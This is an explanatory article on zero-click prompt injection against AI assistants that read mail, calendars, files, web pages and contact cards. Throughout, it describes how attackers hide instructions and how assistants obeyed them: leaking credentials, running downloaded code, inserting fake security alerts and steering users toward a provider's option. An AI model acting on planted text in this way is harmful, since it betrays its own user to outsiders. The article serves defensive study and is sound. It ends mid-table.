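# Zero-click attacks on AI assistants that read email, calendars and documents

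## What these assistants are, and what "zero-click" means

A personal AI assistant is a language-model system that reads a user's mail, calendar or files and may act in those accounts. Microsoft 365 Copilot, Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude can all work this way. People ask them to summarise a week of messages, find the current version of a budget or move a meeting. Much of what an assistant reads comes from other people, including strangers, because anyone who has a user's address can send them an email or an invitation. In a zero-click attack, an outsider puts instructions into such an item and the assistant follows them, even though the user has not clicked on, opened or approved the item.

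An attacker can do much less with a chatbot that has no access to anyone's accounts. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) contrasts a language model that takes one input and gives one output with an agent, which keeps information between exchanges, plans a series of steps and uses outside tools to change things. Chu considers input and output filters adequate for the simple model. An agent has more places where hostile text can enter, and it can do more once that text is inside.

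### How an assistant answers a request

Microsoft 365 Copilot works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office software. According to Microsoft, when a user types a request, Copilot searches the user's emails, documents, chats and calendar events for relevant material and adds text from what it finds to the request. Microsoft calls this step grounding. Copilot then sends the expanded prompt to the language model, checks the response, sometimes looks up more material, and returns the result to the app.

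Suppose a user asks what she needs to bring to Thursday's client meeting. The model may receive her question together with the invitation, a few emails that mention the client and part of a slide deck. She sees the answer, perhaps with citations, but not everything the model received.

For customers with the add-on licence, Microsoft turns on this access to work data by default and limits it to content the user already has permission to see. This limit keeps one employee from using Copilot to read another's private files, but it doesn't protect against a stranger's email, because the user has permission to read her own inbox.

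Many requests require the model to run more than once. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes how a central model in Gemini draws up a list of tasks and carries them out through specialised agents, such as one for Google Calendar that can find a free hour and send an invitation. The model cannot access the calendar directly. It writes text that names a tool and supplies its inputs, ordinary software runs the tool, and the result goes back to the model as more text. The model then either answers the user or calls another tool.

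A connector is software that lets an assistant read or act in one outside service, or on the local computer. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic created and that ChatGPT and other products now support. The MCP project compares the standard to USB-C, a single type of plug that fits many devices. Developers build MCP servers, which are programs that run on the user's device or on the internet. When a Claude user adds one, it appears as a connector. According to Anthropic, a server can offer data, such as files and records, and tools, which are actions such as searching, creating and modifying. Each tool must carry a label showing whether it can change anything. A connector's permissions match the user's own access to the outside service, so a mailbox connector can potentially reach whatever the mailbox's owner can.

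### Why instructions and data are hard to separate

All of this material reaches the model as one sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, describe how developers try to give the sequence some order by labeling each stretch as coming from the developer, the user or a tool. Each label carries a degree of authority. The model should treat text from a tool, such as an email that a connector has fetched, as information and never as instructions.

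Models do not reliably go by the labels. Ye and colleagues trained a classifier to identify a text's label from a model's internal activity. They trained it on identical passages of web text under different labels, so that only the label could make a difference, then applied it to an ordinary conversation about gardening. With the correct labels, the classifier gave the model's own reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The figure was 83% when the researchers removed every label and 85% when they labelled the whole conversation as the user's words, so the way the text sounded had outweighed the label. The same measure also tracked real failures. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

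In SQL injection, a related weakness in older software, an attacker types database commands into a web page field and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that language models may never have an equivalent fix. A model predicts the next token from the tokens so far, and nothing in that process distinguishes a command from a document. The article calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges can trick into using its own.

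Delimiters and written warnings around untrusted text are useful, but according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) they create no hard security boundary. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) offers a proof that perfect prevention is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in the same internal space, unless something enforces a separation between the two. The proof does not estimate how often attacks will succeed.

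Sources disagree about how much to rely on the model itself to resist attacks. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that in most of the cases the company knows of, attempts to make ChatGPT pass on secrets fail because its training leads it to refuse. OpenAI is describing its own product, however, and its account cannot include attacks that nobody noticed. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, the University of California San Diego and other institutions, conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to tell instructions from data. It recommends treating the model as an untrusted component and enforcing limits in the software around it. OpenAI partly agrees, since it also recommends designing systems to limit the damage when manipulation succeeds.

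### Indirect prompt injection

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content the assistant reads, and the assistant follows them as if the user had given them. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. A candidate hides an instruction to approve the CV in its text. The candidate doesn't need access to the recruiter's system, because the recruiter feeds the CV in.

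The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. Early discussion mostly assumed that the attacker was the user, trying to get a chatbot to break its rules. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker places instructions in text that the system retrieves. They showed that text on a web page, invisible to a human visitor, could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat when it read the page. They argued that when a system fetches and processes outside text, the effect resembles running a stranger's program.

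Greshake and colleagues also wrote that an attacker could deliver the text by leaving it where a search would find it, tricking a user into pasting it, or sending it, for instance in an email that a personal assistant would process. The real-world systems they targeted were Bing Chat and code-completion tools, so the danger to people with an assistant in their inbox was still largely a prediction. They described how such an assistant could read a malicious email, look up personal data and send it on, and how a worm could spread from one mail client to the next.

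Hostile text in an assistant's input does little harm if the assistant can do nothing harmful with it. OpenAI uses two terms from conventional security engineering to describe what an attacker needs. A source is a way to influence the system, and a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. The developer Simon Willison uses a similar idea in his "lethal trifecta", the combination of private data, untrusted content and an exit channel in one system. An exit channel is any route by which data can leave the assistant for a place an outsider can read.

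### Three grades of zero-click

The expression "zero-click" comes from attacks on phones. In 2025 the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, examined the phones of European journalists and found traces of Graphite, spyware made by Paragon. The attackers had used a flaw in how Apple's iOS processed a maliciously crafted photo or video shared through an iCloud link, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *European Journalists Targeted by Paragon Spyware, Citizen Lab Confirms*. The phone processed the item automatically, so the owner did not have to tap or open anything. Apple fixed the flaw in iOS 18.3.1.

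The term "zero-click" became common for assistants with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, call it the first real-world zero-click prompt injection in a production system. The term fits assistants less well than phones, because a phone processes an incoming message whatever its owner is doing, whereas many assistants stay idle until somebody asks them something. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* uses the phrase "little or no user interaction" for a set of attacks that the security firm Zenity presented at the Black Hat conference. That phrase covers both attacks that need some user action and attacks that need none.

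Nassi and colleagues used a finer scale when they rated attacks on Gemini. An attack earned three points if it needed no interaction at all, which they call "0-click". It earned two if a frequent request triggered it, such as a question about recent emails or the next meetings, and one if the request was unusual, such as asking for recent Google Docs. Attacks that required extensive cooperation from the user earned nothing. Their scale measures how often the trigger occurs. For following a message through an assistant it is more useful to ask what the user's request had to do with the hostile item, and this gives three grades:

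- **On arrival (grade 1).** The assistant processes the item as soon as it comes in, with no request from the user. For example, an assistant sorts new mail into folders overnight, and reads a hotel's newsletter at three in the morning while the user is asleep.
- **On an unrelated request (grade 2).** The assistant pulls the item in while it answers an ordinary question about something else. The user asks how much of the travel budget is left, and the search brings up the hotel's newsletter along with the finance team's spreadsheet, because both mention travel costs.
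- **On a request about the item (grade 3).** The user asks the assistant to read or handle the inbox, event or file that holds the text. She asks what is on her calendar tomorrow, and the assistant reads every event, including an invitation from someone she has never met.

Grade 3 can be counted as zero-click because the user never chose to open the stranger's invitation, and answering questions about her calendar is what the product is for. A strict reader might exclude it, since she did ask for her calendar. She has some influence over the risk at this grade through how she words her request. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* warns that a very broad instruction, such as telling an agent to review all emails and do whatever they require, makes it easier for hidden text to mislead the model. With on-arrival processing, she makes no request that she could word more carefully. When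 she asks about something unrelated, she has no practical way of knowing which question will lead the assistant to retrieve the item.

One-click attacks are different because the victim has to follow a link. Reprompt, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot, and SearchLeak both required this. The victim can refuse to click, and an employer's link filters and phishing training can help prevent the click. None of these protections applies to an email that sits in the inbox until the assistant reads it.

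### CVE numbers and severity scores

A CVE number identifies one software flaw in a public catalogue. It consists of a year and a serial number, as in CVE-2025-32711, the number for EchoLeak. The record, which GCVE (2025) reproduces, contains a one-sentence description, the affected product, the type of weakness, dates and a link to the vendor's notice. A CVE number does not mean that anyone has used the flaw against a victim.

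Most entries also carry a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). FIRST, the association of incident-response teams that owns the system, requires anyone who publishes a score to include its vector, a short string of letters that records the judgement behind each part of the score. Vectors help explain why two organisations' scores for the same flaw can differ. Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3 (critical), while the US government's National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high). Both marked user interaction as "none", but they disagreed about whether the damage reached beyond the vulnerable component and whether an attacker could alter data as well as read it.

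User interaction can shift a score about as much. CVSS 3.1 computes how easy a flaw is to exploit as

8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction,

where the last factor is 0.85 if the attack needs no user and 0.62 if it does. For EchoLeak the product is 3.9. Had the scorers marked interaction as "required", it would have been 2.8, Microsoft's total would have come to 8.2 and the database's to 6.5. Each would have dropped a category, from critical to high and from high to medium.

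The definitions leave room to argue about whether asking an assistant a question counts as interaction. Under the older wording in CERT/CC's *User Interaction*, interaction is required if a user must "take some action before the vulnerability can be exploited". An on-arrival attack needs no such action. When an unrelated request triggers the attack, a literal reader would say that the user acted by asking. A vendor or researcher could answer that she was only using the product normally and that nobody had to trick her into anything.

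Version 4 of the system, available since November 2023 according to Red Hat, splits the category in two. "Passive" covers limited interaction that the user would regard as involuntary, which seems to fit grade 2 and probably grade 3. "Active" covers specific, conscious interaction with the attacker's material, or actions that undermine a protection. Many records still use version 3.1, which does not separate the two.

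Even for phones, a flaw's score does not always match the "zero-click" label. FORCEDENTRY, a 2021 exploit, put Pegasus spyware on iPhones without a click, yet the vector for the flaw it used, CVE-2021-30860, lists user interaction as required. The scorers most likely had in mind a person opening a malicious file, which is how most attackers would have had to use the flaw.

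## How a stranger's message reaches the assistant

Outsiders can get text to an assistant through email, calendar invitations, shared documents, web pages, and contact cards and location pins sent in chat apps. These routes differ in who can use them, how much of the item the model receives, and how much of it the user is likely to notice. The text has no effect until something makes the assistant read it.

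### Email

An email sender needs neither an account with the recipient's provider nor the recipient's approval, so the spam filter is usually the only check on incoming messages.

A model that reads mail typically receives the sender, the subject and the text of the message. Nassi and colleagues attacked Gemini using only simple text in the subject line of an email or invitation. The user sees the sender, the subject and perhaps the first line in her inbox, and the rest only if she opens the message. Even then she may not see all of it, because a sender can format words so the mail program doesn't display them.

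The attacker's text can also be in plain view. The Hacker News describes a test in which the security firm Varonis connected OpenClaw, a popular AI agent that people run on their own machines, to a Gmail inbox full of invented business mail. An email from an outside Gmail address, posing as a team lead, asked for access to a company system during a supposed emergency. The agent found mock passwords and access keys in the mailbox and sent them back, although its instructions told it to verify senders first. Varonis calls this "agent phishing" and distinguishes it from prompt injection because the email made a believable request instead of hiding instructions in data. No patch fixes it, and Varonis recommends limiting what the agent can do on its own.

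For email, the most important settings are the ones in the assistant that control whether it can read the whole mailbox and whether it receives new messages automatically.

### Calendar invitations

A calendar invitation usually arrives as a file attached to an email, but the calendar program may turn it into an event before the user responds. According to the security company Rapid7, Outlook and Google Calendar in certain configurations create a tentative event even if the user never opens the email.

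Google's *Manage invitations in Calendar* describes three settings that control when an invitation appears on a user's calendar. With "From everyone", every invitation sent directly to the user's address appears. With "Only if the sender is known", an invitation appears automatically if the sender is in her contacts, belongs to her organisation or has interacted with her before. With the third setting, an event appears only after she responds to the email invitation. Google introduced the known-senders option in July 2022, in *Prevent spam by adding invitations from known senders only to your calendar*.

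Sources disagree about Google Calendar's default setting for adding invitations. Note's *New admin controls for adding invitations to Google Calendar*, a summary of a Google announcement from August 2026, says the default is "From everyone". *How to allow Google Calendar invitations from unknown senders*, which the scheduling company Calendly updated in September 2026, says Google adds events automatically only when the user has interacted with the sender before. The default probably differs between accounts. Figueiredo, in *Google Calendar "Unknown senders" email invitations*, writes that the stricter setting is on by default "for some users". Employers also choose their own defaults, which employees can override, according to Google's *Automatically add events to calendars*. Since August 2026, administrators have also been able to restrict which options employees can choose.

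Brown University moved everyone to Google Calendar's known-senders setting in 2026 because unsolicited events were bypassing its anti-phishing services and appearing on calendars, often without an accompanying email (Grossi, 2026, *Google Calendaring with Outside Collaborators*). Users can switch back if the change disrupts their work.

The known-senders setting gives less protection to someone whose assistant also reads her email, because the stranger's invitation still arrives in her inbox, where the assistant can find the same text. The setting also applies only to new invitations, so existing events stay on the calendar. A user can remove one by blocking its sender. Since August 2026, blocking a sender has deleted the current event and stopped further invitations from that person, according to Google (2026).

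Outlook gives users less control. By default, it places meeting requests on the calendar as tentative so that nobody else books the same time. UWM's help page *M365 Outlook (How To) Prevent Tentative Meeting Invites Appearing on Calendar* shows where to turn this off, though users who do so must then process replies to invitations by hand. Fox News reports that the new version of Outlook has no such setting. Microsoft gives administrators a command that controls how a mailbox handles meeting requests, but according to Microsoft's *Set-CalendarProcessing*, it only affects resource mailboxes, which represent meeting rooms and equipment.

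Criminals already use calendar invitations to attack people. *Quarantined, but still on your calendar* (Zorz, 2026) reports that email security providers have seen a sharp rise in malicious invitations. TechSpot's *PSA* reports that an invitation can reach the calendar even when the spam filter catches the email that carried it. It cites the security company Sublime for a rise of about 33,000% in these attacks between May and September 2026. That figure may be unreliable, because TechSpot also reports that attacks at least doubled from May to June and then grew by more than 1,000% a month, which would compound to far more than 33,000%. These invitations carry links for a person to click, and the figures don't show how many, if any, contained instructions for an assistant.

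An assistant that reads the calendar may receive an event's title, description, location and guest list, but the usual day or week view shows the user little more than the title. Users also have less reason to open the description now that Google Calendar has begun to extract Zoom, Teams and Webex links from incoming invitations and show them as a "Join video call" button.

### Shared documents

A stranger can send a document as an attachment or share it through a service such as Google Drive. Employers can at least partly block the second route by limiting outside sharing to approved domains.

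Outside text also gets into documents that the user trusts. A budget in the company's own folder may contain a comment from an external reviewer or a paragraph pasted from a supplier's email. The assistant cannot determine who wrote each part of the file from the user's permission to see it.

The model usually receives passages of extracted text. Extraction tends to discard layout and colour, so white text on a white page can reach the model looking like any other sentence. The user sees the page as its author formatted it, if she opens it at all. In June 2026 Google extended its "external" badges to the Drive, Docs, Sheets and Slides apps on phones, and to comments and sharing notices, according to iThome's *Google Workspace*. A badge can make a user more careful about a file, but only if she sees the badge.

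### Web pages

Anyone can publish a web page, and many sites let visitors add reviews or comments to other people's pages. The writer cannot easily choose whose assistant will read the text, because an assistant must first visit the page or find it in a search.

The model may receive text from a web page's code that a browser would never display. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* gives the example of a user who asks OpenClaw to research a topic and write social media posts about it. OpenClaw searches the web and takes in the results, including any instructions in the page code. It may also be able to run commands and read passwords on the same computer. The user sees the finished posts and perhaps a list of sources. The risk depends on whether the assistant can browse without asking and which other tools it can use while browsing.

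### Contact cards and location pins

In a chat app, anyone who can message the user can usually send her a contact or a location. The assistant's list of permitted senders determines whether a stranger can also message the assistant directly. The Hacker News reports that an InfoSec Write-ups analysis found faults in the lists used by five OpenClaw extensions, those for Slack, Discord, Matrix, Zalo and Microsoft Teams. The software identified permitted people by display name, which users can change, so an outsider could get onto the list by taking a permitted person's name. OpenClaw has fixed all five faults.

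In June 2026 the security company Imperva showed that a stranger could also reach OpenClaw through a contact, location or vCard (a standard file format for contact details) that the user passed on to it. Imperva's *Compromise OpenClaw with Prompt Injections in Message Objects* explains that OpenClaw marked text from web pages as untrusted but wrote these items directly into the prompt, where the model had no reliable way to tell where a person's name ended and an instruction began.

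OpenClaw passed only some fields to the model, and the name was the only free text it always included from a shared contact. Imperva planted its text in the full-name field of a vCard and in the label that accompanies a location's coordinates. The user could not see the planted text. The chat app showed only the first few characters of a long contact name, but the model received the whole name.

Imperva ran its tests with a preview version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The planted text contained instructions for the agent to download and run a program from a server that the researchers controlled. OpenClaw can run commands on its host computer, and it followed the instructions in all three cases. The program only created an empty file, as proof that it had run. This is a grade 3 attack because the victim first had to give the item to the assistant, for example by asking it to look up a new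 business contact.

The same instruction failed when the researchers hid it in a picture. Imperva attributes this to models having seen many attacks in images during training and few in contact cards. OpenClaw also sent images without the untrusted marker, so the missing marker does not fully explain why the other attacks worked. Imperva tested one model and gives no success rates.

Imperva reported its findings to OpenClaw's developers before publishing them. In version 2026.4.23, the developers moved contact names, vCard fields and location labels out of the main prompt and into a separate channel for untrusted information. Imperva gives no test results for the new version. It also found similar patterns in other assistants, which it does not name. According to Imperva, no standard comparable to MCP governs how chat software should present a contact or a location to a model.

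### What makes the assistant read the item

Software can push the item to the assistant. For example, OpenClaw users can set up a hook, a rule that makes one program notify another when something happens, to pass each new email to the agent. This makes the on-arrival attacks of grade 1 possible, but only where someone has turned such a feature on.

Other automatic features read stored files. Google has an open beta in which Gemini evaluates files in Drive and labels them according to an administrator's instructions, without a user's request. An attacker would gain less by planting a hostile file there than by targeting an agent that can send mail, since the feature's task is to apply a label.

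A search can also bring the item in. Ask Gemini, which Google added to its Chat app in August 2026, looks through Gmail, Drive and Calendar to answer a question. Many assistants search by meaning as well as, or instead of, matching words. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts about similar things get similar vectors. The system does the same with the user's question and compares the two, commonly by cosine similarity:

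sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here q is the vector for the question and d is the vector for a stored item. The result lies between −1 and 1, and a higher number means a closer match. The system gives the model only the few closest matches. If it gives the model five, a stranger's email is included only when fewer than five other items score higher. This is the usual mechanism behind grade 2.

At grade 3 the item faces much less competition, because the user has asked about the place that contains it. The assistant may still read the text without obeying it. *Invitation Is All You Need!* included an attack that began with a planted calendar event. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) notes that the event could take effect whenever the user asked about her calendar, but did not always do so.

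### How often a search returns a planted item

Much of the early research on indirect prompt injection left out the search step. Researchers placed the hostile text directly in the model's input, or had the user ask about the latest email, which contained the hostile text. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a search would return the text.

The researchers used 11 public document collections, on subjects from finance to medicine, each containing between about 26,000 and 8.8 million items. For each of 100 questions per collection, they planted one hostile item and checked whether it appeared in the top five results. Plain hostile text unrelated to the question never appeared there. Text optimised for a particular question appeared almost every time in seven of the collections, and typically more than 80% of the time in the two hardest.

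The size of the collection made no visible difference, but the number of genuine documents that closely matched the question mattered more. In one collection of web passages, the fifth-best genuine match had an average similarity of 0.75 when the attack succeeded and as much as 0.82 when it failed. This suggests that a stranger's email would be less likely to reach the assistant when dozens of the user's own messages answer the question well than when hardly any address it.

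Chang and colleagues then tested complete agents on real emails from Enron, the failed energy company whose mail is public. They generated ten ordinary questions from one employee's mailbox, such as asking for a summary of how the company confirmed deals with brokers, and planted one email for each question. Although the agents often reworded the question before searching, they still retrieved the optimised email nearly every time. An older, simpler technique also worked every time in four of the five tests with GPT-4o, and 56% of the time in the fifth. The barrier in the paper's title is therefore high for text that ignores the user's question, but much lower for text written with it in mind.

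The outcome then depended on the agent and the attacker's aim. The table gives success rates for the stronger of the two optimised versions, over ten questions run five times each.

| What the attacker wanted | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| A false answer chosen by the attacker | 16% | 4% |
| A phishing link in the agent's outgoing email | 84% | 74% |
| Self-copying instructions in the agent's outgoing email | 18% | 64% |
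| A phishing email to every contact | 98% | 84% |
| Code that steals login keys, with a single agent | 2% | 22% |
| Code that steals login keys, with several agents | 80% | 36% |

GPT-4o almost always refused to run the attacker's code when working alone, but ran it in four out of five attempts when working in a team of agents. Chang and colleagues suggest that the agent that runs code has less reason to be suspicious because it receives only a teammate's request, not the email or the user's question.

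In every run the user had asked a question, so the attack is grade 2, although the paper describes the key theft as needing "zero user interaction". The attacker also had to anticipate that question and know, or guess well, which embedding model the target used. Text optimised for one small open model appeared in the top results only 10% of the time when the search used OpenAI's embedding model. Chang and colleagues did not test searches that combine meaning with keywords, or systems that re-rank the results before passing them to the model, and acknowledge that either might weaken the attack. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the success rates after retrieval may not hold for current models.

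## False summaries, and what criminals are known to have sent

The most limited assistants can only write to their user, not send mail, change a calendar or run a program, so an attacker who controls their output still needs the user to act on it. ReversingLabs, a security company, quotes Ben Gibney calling a summariser with permission to send emails or approve requests "a much higher-severity target".

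Suppose an invoice arrives with a hidden paragraph meant for any AI that reads it. The user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, and the assistant lists changing the supplier's bank details as an urgent task, though nobody at her company set it. So far the attack is zero-click at grade 3, because she asked about her inbox and never opened the invoice. The attacker gets paid only if she then changes the details.

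### How hidden text changes a summary

If an email contains an instruction that fits the task of summarising, such as one to end the summary with a security notice, the model may treat it as part of the task. The model often summarises the rest of the email accurately, so the false notice appears below a summary that the user can verify.

The sender usually wants to hide the instruction from the user. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, lists four common hiding places identified by the email security company Barracuda: comments in the email's code, text made invisible by styling, encoded data, and zero-width characters. Whether the hidden content reaches the model depends on how the tool extracts and prepares the email, as Arntz (2026) notes in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant*. For example, a tool that first removes code comments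 would not pass on an instruction hidden in one.

In 2025, researchers at 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI models, demonstrated the technique against Gemini for Workspace, Google's assistant in its office software. They used an ordinary-looking email that had no suspicious link or attachment but contained hidden text. SmarterMSP explains that this text could have a font size of zero or match the colour of the background. When Gemini summarised the email, it added a false security warning. Arete's *Google Gemini Flaw Hijacks Email Summaries for Phishing* says such a warning could send the user to a phishing site. Spam filters that look for bad links and attachments had little to detect, because the warning was not visible until Gemini wrote it.

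The security company Permiso found a similar weakness in Microsoft Copilot. Permiso's *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH* describes tests of three ways to summarise email: the "Summarize" button in Outlook, the Copilot chat pane beside the message, and Copilot in Teams. When the email was short and the instruction obvious, Copilot detected the problem and refused. When the researchers added more legitimate content, the results varied. The Outlook button sometimes gave a normal summary and sometimes included fragments of the planted text. The chat pane was usually more cautious, though it complied in some email programs. Copilot in Teams was the most likely to give a normal summary followed by the attacker's addition.

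Permiso gives no success rates, so its results show that the attack was possible but give little evidence of how reliable it was. They also show that testing one version of an assistant is not enough. A user whose request fails in Outlook may try again in Teams, because she thinks of both as Copilot.

In some tests Copilot also looked up recent Teams messages and placed their content inside the false alert's link, so a click would have sent that content to the attacker. Copilot could do this because it had permission to search Teams as well as read the email. Permiso reported the flaw on 23 January 2026, Microsoft reproduced it within five days, and fixes had reached all the affected products by 11 March. Microsoft catalogued it as CVE-2026-26133, an information disclosure flaw. STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), a copy of the entry, shows a severity score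 of 7.1 and lists user interaction as "required".

### ChatGPhish and made-to-order phishing pages

In May 2026 Permiso published ChatGPhish, which applied the same idea to web pages that ChatGPT summarises. The researchers added an instruction to the description page of a project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. When a user asked ChatGPT to summarise the page, it described the project correctly, then added a notice that a new device had been added to the user's account and gave a link for dealing with the problem. The notice looked as if it came from OpenAI, but the link led to a site the researchers had chosen.

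ChatGPhish needed ChatGPT only to read the page and display links in its answer, so it worked without access to an inbox. eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* adds that ChatGPT could also display images, so an attacker could include a QR code or a tracking pixel. The victim would scan the QR code with her phone, away from the protections on her work computer. A tracking pixel is a tiny image on the attacker's server. Loading it could reveal the user's IP address and details of her browser even if she ignored the warning. This requires no click, but it doesn't expose her documents. According to eWeek, OpenAI had apparently not fixed the problem when Permiso published, despite two reports from the researchers.

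A fixed warning works only on users who find it plausible. Radware's *The AI Is the Phisher* demonstrates an attack in which the assistant fits the deception to the user's request. The researchers put instructions in a shared document or email. When the user asked for help finding a product on Amazon, the assistant built a web page that resembled an Amazon checkout and offered it as the answer. The page asked for a password, a delivery address and card details. This looks like a grade 2 attack, because the user had asked about shopping, not the document. She still had to click to download the page, open it and fill it in, so she had several chances to notice that something was wrong.

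### Why users may believe the assistant

A false security alert in an inbox appears under a stranger's name and address, but in a summary it appears in the assistant's panel and usual format. Andi Ahmeti, the Permiso researcher who found the Copilot flaw, told Underhill (2026), in *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface*, that the most interesting finding was "how much more convincing the output became" inside the assistant's interface. Permiso argues that people have learned to be suspicious of emails but have had no similar training about summaries. The developer Apollo Raines likewise told Arntz that people "haven't learned to distrust their AI assistant".

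These are the judgements of experienced people. Permiso did not compare users who saw the alert in an email with users who saw the same alert in a summary. It also acknowledges that people have been ignoring frightening warnings in emails for decades. Some of them will presumably ignore such warnings in summaries too.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring what happens after an assistant makes a manipulated suggestion in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* They studied proactive agents, which offer suggestions and next steps without being asked each time. In the main experiment, an agent running on GPT-5 helped a user choose between three options, such as products or trips. It had access to the user's preferences and past experience. An outside provider could write text attached to its own option but could not see anything about the user. The provider used this text to instruct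 the agent to favour that option, relate it to the user's needs and offer to help the user take it up.

Six language models played the users. Each went through 144 cases with neutral provider text and the same 144 with the manipulated text, in three test environments. The table shows averages across the six models.

| Test environment | Agent recommended the provider's option: neutral → manipulated | Simulated user chose it: neutral → manipulated |
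|---|---|---|
| PARE | 42.9% → 99.8% | 9.5% → 86.9% |
| TGL | 47.5% → 95.6% | 15.9% → 62.8% |
| ProPerSim | 36.0% → 73.5% | 27.0% → 60.6% |

The rise came partly from the agent recommending the option more often. To examine the wording separately, Wang and colleagues took 43 cases from PARE and showed saved proposals to the simulated users again. The users accepted 56% of the proposals in which the agent had only promoted the option, and 91% of those in which it had also correctly connected the option to their needs. The second kind was shorter on average, so extra detail does not explain the difference. When the researchers substituted a configuration that did not match the user's needs, the simulated users rejected every proposal, including the long ones.

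A smaller experiment allowed up to five exchanges about requests such as taking on unpaid work or a recurring commitment. Full approval rose from two of the 25 tasks (8%) to six (24%). After the user resisted, the agent also continued to support the provider's goal more often, in 31% of its immediate replies compared with 21%.

The study only partly matches the case of a false email summary. In both, an outsider controls just some of the text that the assistant reads, and the user makes the final decision. But the provider in the study was selling a real option that met the user's basic requirements, while a criminal's security alert or payment request is false. The simulated users firmly rejected mismatched proposals, which suggests that plausibility matters a great deal, but the experiment did not test whether they would detect fraud. Wang and colleagues also warn against treating their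 percentages as estimates of how real people behave. The study is better evidence that planted text can change an agent's recommendations than that a person would obey a false summary.

### What criminals have put in emails

Evidence that criminals use the technique has to come from messages sent to real targets, not from researchers' demonstrations. An email with hidden instructions is evidence only of an attempt. The attack has worked only if an assistant followed the instructions, and the victim has suffered a loss only if the attacker then obtained money, data or access.

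Barracuda's research of 7 October 2026 provides evidence of attempts. According to Mascellino, the company analysed a campaign whose emails were designed to deceive both the reader and the assistant. The sample looked like internal correspondence, with the same mailbox as sender and recipient, and came from a public-sector domain with a good reputation. It carried a password-protected attachment and gave the reader the password. Password protection makes it hard for security software to inspect a file, and opening this one would have led to stolen login details or malicious software. The email also contained a hidden instruction that could make the assistant's summary present the email as legitimate or urgent, which might lead a recipient who had ignored it to go back to it.

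Barracuda also described an invoice email with hidden instructions for the assistant to list a fraudulent change to a vendor's payment details as a priority action. An employee who made the change could send the next payment to the attacker. Barracuda recommends that a person approve payments and vendor changes. That check can stop the fraud if the approver doesn't rely on the same false summary.

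Mascellino lists the invoice among real-world examples but gives no date, target or number of copies, and Barracuda did not say how widespread the main campaign was. The reports describe what the hidden text could make an assistant do but do not identify an assistant that did it. Barracuda sells email protection, so it sees a large amount of criminal mail but also has a commercial reason to stress new threats. The same applies to KnowBe4, which sells security training and email security. KnowBe4's *Are Your AI Assistants the Next Attack Surface?* warns that indirect prompt injection can get past an assistant's guardrails and compromise the data in an inbox.

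At least a year before Barracuda's report, a phishing campaign targeted security teams' AI systems rather than personal assistants. In August 2025, Red Hot Cyber's *AI Phishing is here! ChatGPT, click here now to avoid losing access!* (2025) reported that researchers had discovered phishing emails with hidden instructions meant to confuse the AI that classifies threats. The attackers wanted the emails to get past this AI and reach people.

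Hidden text in an email is weak evidence of prompt injection by itself, because spammers also hide text to confuse ordinary filters. Microsoft (2026) searched email for a set of invisible characters that can carry instructions to a model. The first version of the search also caught harmless messages, because the flag emojis for England, Scotland and Wales contain the same characters. The refined search showed a sharp rise in matches on 9 February 2026, which came from finance-themed phishing emails that used the characters to evade filters. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) reports more than a million retail-themed phishing emails with hidden text, also aimed at filters. Counting all such messages as attacks on AI assistants would greatly exaggerate the problem.

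### How common planted instructions are on the web

The count for web pages is much better. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 collection of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. The search covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). Many matches came from innocent pages, such as tutorials about prompt injection, so two reviewers checked the matches in groups and, where necessary, one at a time.

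The reviewers confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts. That is about eight pages in every million and one host in 87,000, though Khodayari and colleagues call the practice widespread. The true number is probably higher, because a search for known phrases misses disguised wording, many instructions in other languages, and sites that show the planted text only to AI visitors. They also mention a Google analysis of Common Crawl that found a 32% increase in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026.

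The researchers added 3,312 cases from two search engines for internet-connected servers, which brought the total to 15,387. The next table breaks them down by apparent aim. Some instructions had more than one aim, so the rows add up to more than the total.

| Apparent aim | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI or make it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
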